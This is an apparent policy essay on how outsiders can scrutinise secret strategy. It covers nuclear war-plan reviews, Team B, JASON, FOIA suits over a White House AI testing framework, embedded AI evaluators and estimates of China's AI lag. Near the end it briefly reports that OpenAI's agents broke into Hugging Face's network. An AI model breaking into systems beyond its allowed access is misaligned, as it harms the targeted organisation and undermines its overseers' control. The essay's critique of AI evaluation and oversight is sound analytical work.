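Rathjens asked for an atlas and picked a Soviet city that resembled Hiroshima. The planners had assigned it four weapons, one of them about 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Rathjens recounted this from memory 26 years later, but declassified documents contain a similar, less extreme example. According to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves as Well as Our Enemy"* (2004), the plan's criteria called for three 80-kiloton weapons to destroy a city like Nagasaki, which the United States had devastated with a single 22-kiloton bomb.

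Some of this excess came from a rule about how likely a target's destruction had to be. If each weapon has a 60 percent chance of reaching its target, the chance that at least one of n weapons gets through is 1 − 0.4ⁿ, or about 94 percent with three weapons and 97 percent with four. Rathjens vaguely recalled that the Pentagon had asked for 90 percent destruction and that SAC treated this as a minimum and aimed for 97. In this example, aiming for 97 percent would add a fourth weapon to every target. Rathjens thought the difference hardly mattered for deterring a Soviet attack, but it could greatly increase the number of weapons the air force said it needed.

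Kistiakowsky advised Eisenhower to put the plan into effect, because it was the best that could be expected under the circumstances, and to start a review of the directives behind it. Eisenhower was visibly upset by what he heard and voiced doubts about SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, but he left Power in his post, which astonished Rathjens.

Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) recounts that the next administration's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, ordered a review in March 1961. The army, the navy and two regional commanders also complained that the plan was too destructive. They wanted planners to count damage from fire and radiation as well as from blast, so that fewer weapons would be needed. Power considered the existing guidance adequate, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff replaced it that October, and the next plan offered five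 attack options.

Kistiakowsky probably deserves only part of the credit, because President Kennedy's team already wanted more options. The reform also left much of the excess in place. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) notes that the new plan still assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow.

Meanwhile, it had become harder for outsiders to check the plan. In August 1961 the navy sent SAC the results of its own war game, which civilian organisations had helped to run. Power complained that these organisations might have compromised the plan. He stopped his own staff's manual war games and had the information destroyed. The navy was confident that no secrets had leaked, but the Joint Chiefs barred civilian contractors from war games of current plans.

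### The civilian review of 1989 to 1991

Franklin Miller, who led the later review, was also an insider. He was in charge of American nuclear targeting policy from 1985 to 2001, according to CSIS's *Franklin Miller*. But he was a civilian at the Pentagon, and the officers who wrote the detailed plan did not welcome civilians.

An earlier attempt, under President Reagan, had gone badly. As part of an effort that included Miller, a Pentagon official drafted precise instructions on which weapons to use against which targets. In Janne Nolan's study of nuclear policy, which Brookings (2016) put online, General Jack Merritt dismisses the authors as "penny ante civilian bureaucrats" and recalls that the military got the draft greatly shortened.

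Miller's colleague Gil Klinger later counted 689 weapons aimed at targets within fifty miles of Moscow. Perkovich (2020) recounts this in *The Bomb Still Ticks*, drawing on Fred Kaplan's history *The Bomb*. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Bomb* attributes such numbers partly to planners working separately. Miller's review found that they had issued instructions to attack each of three targets, though a single weapon could have destroyed all three.

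The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* reported in 1991 that a small team of senior Pentagon civilians had completed a two-year review with little input from the White House or other agencies. Their proposals would remove well over 1,000, and perhaps more than 2,000, of about 8,500 nuclear targets. By January 1992, the number of targets had fallen by more than a third since 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992).

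The collapse of the Warsaw Pact removed only about 10 percent of the targets. The rest of these cuts came from reading the president's guidance more realistically and from counting effects such as fallout. The army and navy had asked planners to count those effects in 1961, the plan's first year, so the error of leaving them out lasted about three decades after insiders identified it.

Miller's team had advantages that Kistiakowsky lacked. According to the Los Angeles Times' sources, military leaders had asked for the review, and the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, was willing to spend time on the details. Falling budgets and an expected arms treaty also made a smaller plan attractive. Kistiakowsky reported to a president with about two months left in office.

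People without clearances helped too. Criticism from Congress, academics and the press had created pressure for a review, and the cuts largely confirmed what critics had long suspected. An insider quoted by the Naval Submarine League blames classification for preventing proper oversight of SAC's intelligence, which tended to inflate the threat.

The secrecy also makes it hard to know how long the improvement lasted. General Lee Butler, who took over SAC in 1991, promised to examine every target himself, but the National Security Archive found in 2004 that classification hid whether his reforms had taken hold. Perkovich describes a recurring pattern in which a president orders changes to the plan and believes they have worked, but a successor finds the plan as shocking as before.

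### Team B, 1976

In the mid-1970s the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of advisers from outside the intelligence agencies, believed the agencies were underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. Its chairman proposed that President Ford order a "competitive analysis". William Colby, the director of central intelligence, persuaded the board to wait, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to try it in 1976. The fullest official account is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978).

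The board's members helped choose three outside panels, together called Team B, and gave them access to the same data as the agencies' analysts. Two panels dealt with technical questions, and the third, under Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, dealt with Soviet objectives. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that Pipes handed out a letter from a board member that set out the purpose of the exercise. Board members who thought the official estimates too mild had therefore helped pick the critics and define their task.

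Pipes's panel argued that American analysts had projected their own ideas onto Soviet leaders. The CIA's *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), which the agency has since declassified, records the panel's view that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

Many of the panel's judgements turned out to be wrong. The panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as the Soviets actually had. It found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that one might already be in service. Pavel Podvig argues in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that even a theoretical ability to destroy American missiles in a first strike would probably have brought the Soviet Union no tangible political gain, because the United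 States could still have retaliated.

The official analysts also had a poor record. They had underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force in the 1960s, which gave the board a fair reason to ask for a second opinion. But a 1989 CIA review found that from 1974 to 1986 the official estimates had exaggerated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernise its long-range forces. Pipes's panel was therefore pushing analysts to raise estimates that were already too high.

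The panel still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the faults the panel identified, such as looking at each weapons program in isolation, persist. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, an assessment in the CIA's files, calls the charge of constant underestimation "far too simplistic" but agrees that analysts did too little to understand Soviet thinking. Pipes's panel could be right that the analysts' method had a weakness even if it was wrong about what a better method would find.

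The Senate committee supported outside review but concluded that the choice of members had predetermined the panel's findings. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious opponents. Someone then leaked a garbled account of the dispute to the press. The committee rejected a press report that Team B had completely reversed the official estimate. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan observed, however, that Team B's central idea had gone "from heresy to respectability" in about a year.

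Moynihan defended the choice of members by arguing that the board wanted to know why earlier estimates had been too low, so it made sense to ask people who disagreed with those estimates. His argument works best if readers know that a panel is arguing one side, and if someone of equal standing argues the other. Senator Gary Hart thought the exercise had intimidated analysts with more balanced views.

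The two technical panels had less trouble. The committee found a real exchange of views between them and the official analysts, and judged the panels' contribution constructive. Their questions were narrower, and shared data could resolve more of the disagreement. A review of how the NSA scores hacking tests would resemble their work, while a review of what China intends to do with AI would be closer to the work of Pipes's panel.

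### JASON and the Pentagon's boards

JASON is a standing group of about 70 scientists that has advised the government on technical problems since around 1960. Its members choose their own successors, so an official who dislikes their advice can't replace them with friendlier experts. But government sponsors pay for the studies and largely control who reads them. Many reports are classified, and sponsors sometimes withhold unclassified ones too. The Department of Agriculture refused to release an unclassified JASON report on new techniques for evaluating crop production, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019).

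An official can also stop paying the experts. In 2019 the Pentagon's office for research and engineering dropped JASON's contract and refused to discuss the decision. A nuclear weapons agency kept the group going with a short contract, as Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019) reports. Congress then told the Pentagon to keep using JASON. The Pentagon requested no money for the group, so the House added $3 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

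JASON was still operating in 2026. In March, the Pentagon's research and engineering office placed a one-year order, worth up to $7 million, for the MITRE Corporation to manage the group's work (HigherGov, 2026). In May, the Pentagon began looking for an organisation to take over when MITRE's main contract expired on August 27, according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*. The head of the research and engineering office also supervises the Pentagon's AI office, so a harsh JASON report on military AI could embarrass the official whose office pays for the group.

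The Defense Science Board was closer to the Pentagon, because the department appointed its members, but the board could still be blunt. In a 1997 report that Nolan cites, it argued that the Pentagon had yet to seriously address unconventional threats.

Hegseth merged the board with the Defense Innovation Board in January 2026, as the Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) announced. The Defense Innovation Board had proposed the AI ethics principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) points out that Hegseth's AI strategy, from the same month as the merger, does not mention those principles.

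The Department of War later announced that it had appointed 33 people to the merged board, selected for their "disruptive mindset" and commitment to American troops. The department wants "fast, coherent guidance" in place of competing recommendations. One board will probably give the secretary clearer advice than two. But when two boards disagree, the secretary learns that experts dispute the question, which a single agreed recommendation may hide.

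### The AI commission and its court case

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise it and the president. Members of Congress chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the rest. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission, and other commissioners worked for Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. They understood the technology well, but some of their employers sold AI or cloud services to the government.

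At first the commission met in private and resisted requests for its records. EPIC sued in 2019, and that December Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the commission was subject to the Freedom of Information Act. In June 2020 he ruled that it also had to follow the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings and public access to committee papers, with exceptions for classified subjects.

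The commission then held public meetings and published its final report in March 2021. Outsiders could read its arguments as well as its conclusions, and contest positions such as its opposition to a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons. The commission closed that October, as Congress had planned.

The ruling is useful because it means a member's clearance does not by itself make the whole group's work secret. A panel can discuss a classified threshold in private and hold the rest of its meetings in public. But the advisory committee law would not necessarily cover a consultant hired alone or a group of only federal employees, so officials who want to avoid open meetings have some freedom to choose a different kind of review.

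### Outside lawyers in the surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance, once heard almost exclusively from government lawyers. In 2015 Congress told the court to keep a list of at least five outsiders who are eligible for clearances. If a case raises a new or significant legal question, the judges must appoint one of them unless they find it inappropriate. Both lawyers and experts in communications technology can serve. Congress set no expiry date for the arrangement.

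The outside lawyers have won at least one important argument. In 2018 they told the court that the FBI's rules did not require proper records of searches for Americans' communications. The judge largely agreed, and in 2019 an appeals court upheld the requirement to keep such records. The FBI changed its rules, and the government published redacted versions of the opinions.

The lawyers were effective because a judge had to rule on their argument and the FBI needed the court's approval for its rules. JASON lacks this advantage because a sponsor can read its report and do nothing. The lawyers' power is still limited, since the court decides whether to appoint them and they can't appeal on their own. No judge reviews the NSA's threshold for AI models, so copying this arrangement would mean giving someone the authority to reject the threshold.

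### Britain's defence review

In 2024 the British government asked three people from outside the defence ministry to lead a review of defence policy: George Robertson, a former NATO secretary general; Richard Barrons, a retired general; and Fiona Hill, a Russia specialist who had worked in the White House. The ministry supported their work, and the government published the review in June 2025. Its proposals included a digital network that would use AI to help connect sensors to weapons.

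The government accepted all 62 recommendations at once, but it had also set the terms of the review, which ruled out any challenge to keeping nuclear weapons. The reviewers may have persuaded ministers, or recommended only what they knew ministers would accept. The public can't tell which without seeing the advice the reviewers considered and dropped.

Now that the review is complete, its leaders no longer have a right to see secret files. The ministry promised an investment plan in autumn 2025 showing how it would pay for the recommendations, but had not published it by the end of that year. Reviewers whose role ends at publication can complain about such delays but can't investigate the causes from inside the ministry.

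### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to give outsiders access on terms that resemble a security clearance, although the secrets are the company's rather than the government's. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

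METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic* followed in November. It concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

That reason is plausible, because a description of what speeds up research could help a competitor copy it. But Anthropic also benefits if outsiders can't test a finding about its own safety. Readers know the conclusion and that the best evidence is missing, so they have to rely on METR's judgement. They are still better off than if Anthropic could also hide the fact that it had made redactions.

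OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups the same month. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication. If a delay keeps a flaw in a model from the public for four months, customers may already have moved to the next model.

Bank examiners have a legal right to enter a bank and can order it to change its conduct. METR, by contrast, has access because Anthropic agreed to it, and would lose much of its best information if Anthropic withdrew that access. Access to a company also does not include access to government secrets. An evaluator might know a model better than anyone at the NSA and still be unable to find out whether the agency's test measures the model properly.

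### Reviewing a secret AI threshold

Suppose the NSA invited five outsiders to examine the hypothetical hacking test that allows one attempt per task. If all five were former NSA employees, they might overlook the problem with that rule for the same reason the test's designers did.

The agency could instead let the intelligence committees, a scientific academy and its own director each name some of the reviewers. For a disputed question, such as whether the threshold is too high, it could appoint two panels to argue opposite sides. This would provide the sharp disagreement Moynihan wanted without leaving junior staff to argue one side. Two panels would also cost more, and more people would be able to leak classified information.

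The reviewers would need to choose what they look at. Rathjens learned more about the war plan when he asked for an atlas. He also described another visit to Omaha, when General Power wanted a committee to support a new bomber. Power cleared its members, on his own initiative, to see satellite photographs that few people were allowed to view. He pointed to railway spurs and remote roads and called them future missile sites, but the committee saw no evidence that they were. Officials can grant access to win an argument, and reviewers who see only a prepared briefing may not notice what it omits.

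Publishing criticism is harder for experts with clearances. A professor who accepts access to highly classified material usually has to submit related writing to the government before she publishes it. She might have to wait for approval to criticise public hacking benchmarks, which she could do freely before, or avoid the subject in case she revealed something by accident. An agency that gave clearances to every leading critic could therefore reduce public criticism without intending to.

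A short public statement would reduce this drawback. The panel could announce that it had found a serious flaw in the scoring, and whether the NSA had corrected it, without describing the tasks. If the agency objected that even this would tell an adversary that the test was weak, it could agree to release the statement after a fixed delay, long enough to repair the test. Without a deadline, the wait can be very long. Kistiakowsky gave Eisenhower four reasons for reviewing the war plan's directives, and three of them are still blank in the government's published copy of his memo.

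The panel's report should also record disagreement. SAC's historians included an appendix on formal disputes among the planners and how they were settled. By contrast, Senator Malcolm Wallop complained that dissenting views in the intelligence estimates had long been confined to "little footnotes". If four reviewers approve the one-attempt rule and the fifth objects, the next NSA director needs to see the objection and the reasons for it. A report that gives only the majority's conclusion would make the director less likely to reopen the question.

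Finally, a reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften her criticism. Congress could reduce this pressure by giving panel members fixed terms and paying them from a budget that the NSA does not control. A five-year term would also let them check whether the agency had changed the test. They would still need time away from the panel to work on current models, or their knowledge would become outdated.

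## Challenge through information requests and the courts

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for a record without a clearance or a need to know, whereas even an expert with a clearance needs an invitation to see a secret plan. The requester chooses what to ask for and can sue if the agency refuses, in which case a judge independent of the agency reviews its response.

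### How a request works

The requester describes the records and writes to an agency likely to hold them. The agency ordinarily has 20 working days to respond, plus ten more in unusual circumstances, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024) in a suit over AI records. Agencies often take much longer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that people filed a record 1.7 million requests in the 2025 fiscal year and that the backlog reached an all-time high. Even simple requests to the Department of Education took an average of 171 days.

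A requester can ask the agency to handle a request ahead of others. A group whose main work is informing the public qualifies if the public urgently needs to know about something the government is doing. The agency has ten days to decide whether to do so, and the group can challenge a refusal in court before the ordinary deadline for answering the request has passed.

An agency may withhold a record only under one of nine exemptions. The table covers the four that matter most for AI strategy.

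| Exemption | What it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information classified under an executive order | The classification must be proper |
| 3 | Information that another statute protects | The statute must cover that kind of information |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information from outside the government | The business must normally keep it private |
| 5 | Internal advice, including advice from lawyers and advice to the president | It usually does not cover a final policy, though some presidential papers are an exception |

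If an exemption covers only part of a record, the agency must release the rest wherever it can reasonably separate the two. For example, if one paragraph of a seven-page plan is classified, the agency should black out that paragraph and release the rest of the plan.

In court, the agency has to prove that an exemption applies. It submits sworn statements and usually a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and the exemption claimed for it and is named after a 1973 case. The requester can then argue, for example, that the exemption for internal advice does not cover a document listed as a final policy. The judge can also read a withheld record in private and order its release.

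This burden of proof is lighter than it sounds. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency*, federal judge Beryl Howell (2013) explains that an agency's justification is sufficient if it appears "logical or plausible". The agency's statements must be reasonably specific, and they carry less weight if other evidence contradicts them or suggests bad faith. The Department of Justice advises agencies that information must meet all four conditions in President Obama's classification order to qualify for Exemption 1. A judge can easily check whether the right official made the decision, but is much less likely to dispute that official's prediction of damage.

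Judges have deferred to the government even when the secret was a legal ruling. In 2014, Judge Amy Berman Jackson let the Justice Department withhold a surveillance court opinion because it was classified, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. Department of Justice*.

Delay can also defeat a request. Pauline Stonehill asked the CIA for records in 2018 on behalf of her late husband's estate, and sued in 2020 because the agency had not responded. After several years of searching, the CIA identified 36 documents, released parts of two and withheld the other 34, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

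Britain's Freedom of Information Act also sets a limit of 20 working days to respond, and a dissatisfied requester can complain to the information commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal. But the act has an absolute exemption for information that comes from or relates to GCHQ, MI5 or MI6. A requester could ask for AISI's own test results, but the exemption would cover anything GCHQ had contributed to them.

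### The suit over the White House framework

On August 7, 2026, days after the White House said the framework for reviewing AI models was finished, Protect Democracy filed a request with the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department bureau that handles export controls. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asks for the framework's text and legal authority and the names of the companies involved. It also asks for the terms, participants and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws.

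The cyber director's office replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science office replied that it could not accept requests sent as attachments, so Protect Democracy had to paste the text into an email. The Treasury and the Commerce bureau had not acknowledged the request by the end of the month, according to a sworn declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026).

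Protect Democracy sued on September 1, three days before the ordinary deadline, claiming that the agencies had failed to speed up the request. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) asked the judge to order a search by September 15 and a full response by September 30. It argued that a later victory would be much less useful because developers were already submitting new models under the hidden rules. GOLD EAGLE also depends on legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats, and Congress had to decide by September 30 whether to renew them.

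Judges do not always accept such arguments. In 2014 Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson refused to order the Justice Department to release surveillance records to the privacy group EPIC within 20 days. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Justice*, she found no irreparable harm in waiting and counted the records' classified status in the government's favour. The department began releasing records about five weeks later anyway.

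Protect Democracy and the government negotiated instead. On September 15 they filed a joint report that narrowed the request to the framework's text, the terms of GOLD EAGLE as given to AI companies, documents naming the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programs.

By then the science office had released 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, learned little from them except that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

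The cyber director's office answered for all four defendants on October 30. It found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* presents this as a refusal despite the September agreement, but such agreements usually commit an agency to search for records and respond, not to release what it finds. Protect Democracy posted the letter and index on its website, and Bot Mutiny gives the details in the table.

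| Withheld records | Date in 2026 | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3, 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 |

The index shows outsiders that officials were naming trusted partners five weeks before they finished the framework, and were still doing so in mid-September. The only record they cited on legal authority is a draft that predates Trump's order by nine days. The four offices may have no finished legal analysis, or another office may have it, such as the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice the draft apparently reflects. The index also lists no terms for GOLD EAGLE. These may be unwritten, or they may be held by CISA, which helps run the clearinghouse but is not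 a defendant.

The government's case seems strongest for withholding the trusted partners' names. Officials wrote that the names came from confidential customer lists, which businesses normally keep private, and that publishing them could help someone steal a model. A judge might still ask why the agencies could not black out the names and release the rest of each message.

The draft order also looks well protected, because Exemption 5 is mainly meant to cover advice given before a decision. The exemptions fit the framework less well. Officials took companies through the text in August, so it is difficult to describe as purely internal, and they had already announced that it was complete. The statute they cite under Exemption 3, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, mainly protects information that companies give the government about cyber threats, whereas the government wrote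 the framework itself. But the government needs only one valid exemption to withhold each passage, so Protect Democracy has to defeat all three.

As of early December, there appears to be no public ruling on any of these grounds.

### From unclassified to classified

Protect Democracy based its case on a White House official's August remark implying that the framework was unclassified. Its *Complaint* (2026) states that the group seeks only the unclassified procedure, not classified information such as the benchmarks or the threshold. By October the government was claiming Exemption 1 for the framework.

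The official may have meant only that most of the text was unclassified. If one paragraph of the framework mentioned the NSA's threshold, that detail could be classified while the ordinary rules around it were not. Exemption 1 would then cover the detail, and the government would need its other two exemptions to withhold the rest.

The document in the index may also differ from the one that companies read. Officials could have prepared an unclassified version for the August meeting and kept a classified one. The agreed request was for the framework's text, so a judge would probably want to know whether a second version existed and, if so, why it was not in the index.

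A third explanation is that someone classified the framework after Protect Democracy asked for it. The classification order allows this if the information has not been officially released to the public. But the agency head, the deputy or a designated senior official must personally take part in the classification or direct it, and must consider each document separately. The decision would be lawful if the text also met the usual conditions for classification, though its timing would invite suspicion.

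A judge could settle much of this by asking who classified the framework, when, and at what level. According to Bot Mutiny, officials wrote in the letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage", a phrase that matches none of the order's three levels. They may have meant "exceptionally grave damage", which defines Top Secret information, but a court would expect more precision in a sworn statement.

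The August remark could help Protect Democracy, since courts give less weight to an agency's statements when other evidence contradicts them. But the official was anonymous and spoke to a reporter, which limits the remark's value. The meeting with companies may be better evidence if the government cannot show that the people who read the text had clearances. Officials also sent the 28 messages to private companies, mostly by email, which raises a similar question because classified information should not be sent by ordinary email.

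### Why a presidential annex is harder to obtain

The framework is in the files of offices that accept FOIA requests. But the National Security Council, which handles most presidential directives on security, is not subject to FOIA, so a requester who wants the annex to NSPM-11 would have to ask an agency that received a copy. The agency could reply that the copy still belongs to the president.

EPIC ran into this problem with National Security Presidential Directive 54 (NSPD-54), a secret cybersecurity directive issued by President George W. Bush. EPIC asked the NSA for the text in June 2009. The NSA passed the request to the National Security Council, and EPIC sued both. In 2011 a judge dismissed the claim against the council but let EPIC continue its case against the NSA for the agency's own copy (EPIC, 2011).

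Two years later Howell ruled that the NSA's copy was not an "agency record". A document is an agency record only if the agency obtained and controls it, meaning the agency can use or dispose of it as it sees fit. The White House had instructed recipients in a memo to share the directive inside their agencies only with people who needed to know, and not to pass it on elsewhere without permission. Howell concluded that the White House had kept control. Neither side had raised this issue, and both declined her invitation to file briefs on it.

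If other judges followed this reasoning, a president could put almost any directive beyond FOIA by attaching a strict cover note. Public Citizen argued in the appeal that Howell had created a barrier that let agencies avoid the exemptions. Her main precedent concerned White House visitor logs, which the Secret Service had to hand over and then delete from its own systems. The NSA, by contrast, had kept its copy of the directive and had work to do under it.

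The appeals court never decided the point. The NSA gave EPIC an unclassified version of the directive on June 5, 2014, almost five years after the request. Both sides then asked the court to drop the appeal and set aside Howell's ruling on the directive, which it did that July, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency*. Her ruling is therefore not binding, though a government lawyer could still use her reasoning.

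A second obstacle is the presidential communications privilege, which falls under Exemption 5. It protects the president's confidential exchanges with close advisers. Unlike the ordinary protection for internal advice, it covers whole documents and can extend to final decisions.

The main ruling on how the presidential communications privilege applies to directives concerns foreign aid. In 2010 President Obama signed PPD-6, a directive on global development, and published a fact sheet about it but not the text. The Center for Effective Government requested the text in 2011 and later sued. Judge Ellen Huvelle of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote in *Center for Effective Government v. U.S. Department of State* (2013) that more than 30 senior people received the directive and that junior staff used it in their work. She ordered the government to let her read it in private,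 and ruled less than six weeks later that the privilege did not apply.

Huvelle reasoned that the privilege exists to protect candid advice, and that releasing a final, widely used instruction would not expose the advice behind it. The government's lawyers relied on an appeal court's remark that the privilege covers final materials, but Huvelle found that the court had never applied the privilege to a final directive. She accused the government of seeking "governance by 'secret law'" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2013).

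Her ruling would help someone requesting an unclassified AI directive, but it would help less with a classified annex. PPD-6 contained no classified information, and the government did not dispute that it was an agency record. The annex to NSPM-11 is classified, and Trump may have restricted its distribution as tightly as Bush did. A requester would have to overcome Exemption 1 as well as the privilege, and might first have to show that an agency controlled its copy.

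A requester might do better to ask for an agency's own rules for carrying out the annex. The agency would clearly control those rules and might release the unclassified parts. In EPIC's case, the NSA released two redacted internal policies years before it released the directive. An AI researcher could learn more from a redacted testing policy than from the presidential order behind it, because the policy is more likely to describe how the agency runs its tests.

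### Two suits over military and intelligence AI

In March 2024, the ACLU requested documents of this kind from the NSA, the Defense Department's inspector general and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The request covered the NSA's AI roadmaps, a five-year plan, a 60-day study of generative AI and assessments of the risks to civil liberties. The ACLU sued the following month, after the agencies missed the deadline.

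The most useful document for an outside critic may be an October 2022 report by the inspectors general of the Defense Department and the NSA. According to the ACLU, they found basic gaps in how the NSA tracked its AI capabilities. The inspectors general had access that outsiders lack, so their report could show a critic where the problems were and what to ask next. It would now be out of date on the agency's technology, but gaps in record-keeping can last for years.

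The case has moved slowly. The two sides were still filing status reports when Mealey's *Parties* covered it along with a similar suit over Defense Department AI. No court appears to have ruled publicly on whether the NSA may withhold the documents.

The War Horse, a nonprofit newsroom that covers the military, sued the Defense Department on September 15, 2026. It wants records showing how Hegseth and other senior officials use generative AI and whether they have entered classified or sensitive information into commercial systems. It had requested the records on July 31, according to Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records* (2026).

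These records could show more about how the department uses AI than a strategy document does. For example, an official's prompts might show whether he asked a model to compare war plans or only to shorten emails. The department will probably claim Exemption 5 for prompts that contain drafts or advice, and Exemption 1 for anything entered on a classified network. It could more easily release the number of users or any written rules on what they may enter.

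### What a court can deliver

A judge in a FOIA case can order an agency to release a record that it has unlawfully withheld, but does not decide whether the policy in the record is sound.

Suppose a researcher requests the NSA's rules for scoring AI models, one of which allows a single attempt per task. The agency would claim Exemption 1, and a judge with no training in AI testing would probably accept a plausible statement that disclosure could help an adversary. If the researcher won, the court would order the NSA to release the rule but would not decide whether it was wrong. She would still have to persuade the NSA or Congress to change it.

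FOIA does not require officials to answer questions, so unless someone had written down why they chose one attempt, a requester could not learn the reason. She might also need a lawyer for several years, although a court can order the government to pay her legal costs if she succeeds.

The delays make FOIA a poor way to challenge a decision about one AI model. Under Trump's order, the government's early access lasts at most 30 days, while Protect Democracy waited 12 weeks for a list of the records being withheld. Requests are better suited to lasting rules, such as who qualifies as a trusted partner or how often an agency must repeat its tests, because a document that arrives two years late can still help a critic if officials are using the same rule.

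## Challenge from outsiders who have no access

Outsiders can challenge a secret strategy without waiting for a court to release documents, because the strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and anyone can test many of them against public evidence. They can also make their objections conditional. A researcher who has never seen the NSA's hacking test can still write that if the agency gives each model one attempt per task, it will underrate a model that attackers can run twenty times. Officials can check her point against the test in private and fix the error without confirming anything.

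### How far China trails

Suppose a secret plan states the size of America's lead in military AI, which the defence department's public strategy leaves out. To check that figure, an outsider could start with public evidence about Chinese models. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was eight months behind, while DeepSeek put the gap at two months, and CAISI and AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. CAISI's two evaluations were more than four months old by December, but both Chinese models are open, so outsiders can rerun the public tests and repeat them on newer models.

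These tests cover only models that outsiders or government testers can use. The real American lead is the lead in released models, plus the number of months by which the best unreleased American model is ahead of the best released one, minus the same figure for China. If the lead in released models is eight months and both countries' unreleased models are four months ahead of their released ones, the real lead is still eight months. If the American figure is two months and the Chinese figure is eight, the real lead is two months.

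Secret information could help with c. A spy might report on an unreleased Chinese model, or satellite pictures might reveal a hidden data centre. Intelligence agencies might also know that someone has stolen an American model, and such a theft could suddenly eliminate the lead. American companies know more about a than most officials do.

| Conclusion from public evidence | Could secret information overturn it? |
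|---|---|
| Chinese developers have at least the abilities that testers found in their open models | Almost certainly not |
| The American lead differs greatly between subjects | Possibly, if unreleased models follow another pattern |
| The lead is about eight months | Yes, in either direction |
| China's army is eight months behind America's | Yes, because nobody tested what either army uses |

Public results therefore give a minimum estimate of what Chinese developers can do. Officials with secret information may have reason to think these developers can do more than their open models show, but hardly ever less. The estimate is only as reliable as the test behind it, since a developer can train a model on a benchmark's published tasks.

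An outsider can also check how much a policy depends on the disputed size of the American lead. The case for a ten-week delay, for example, depends heavily on it. If the government and its trusted partners together held an American model for ten weeks before public release, and Chinese developers kept to their schedule, an eight-month lead would shrink to less than six months. With a two-month lead, an open model of similar ability could come out about a week before the American one.

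The objection to exempting open models from review depends much less on secret information about China. If open models keep improving, one will eventually pass any fixed threshold for hacking ability, and the secret information would mainly change the date when we expect that to happen.

### Open and undisclosed findings

Outsiders can do much more when the finding is public. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's network in July 2026, published analyses appeared within weeks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, the incident prompted global debates about how to oversee such systems.

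Two sets of discoveries about encryption became public in the same week and allow a closer comparison. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist future quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, an outside panel of cryptographers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. Anthropic had shown the results to several of the panel's members two weeks earlier.

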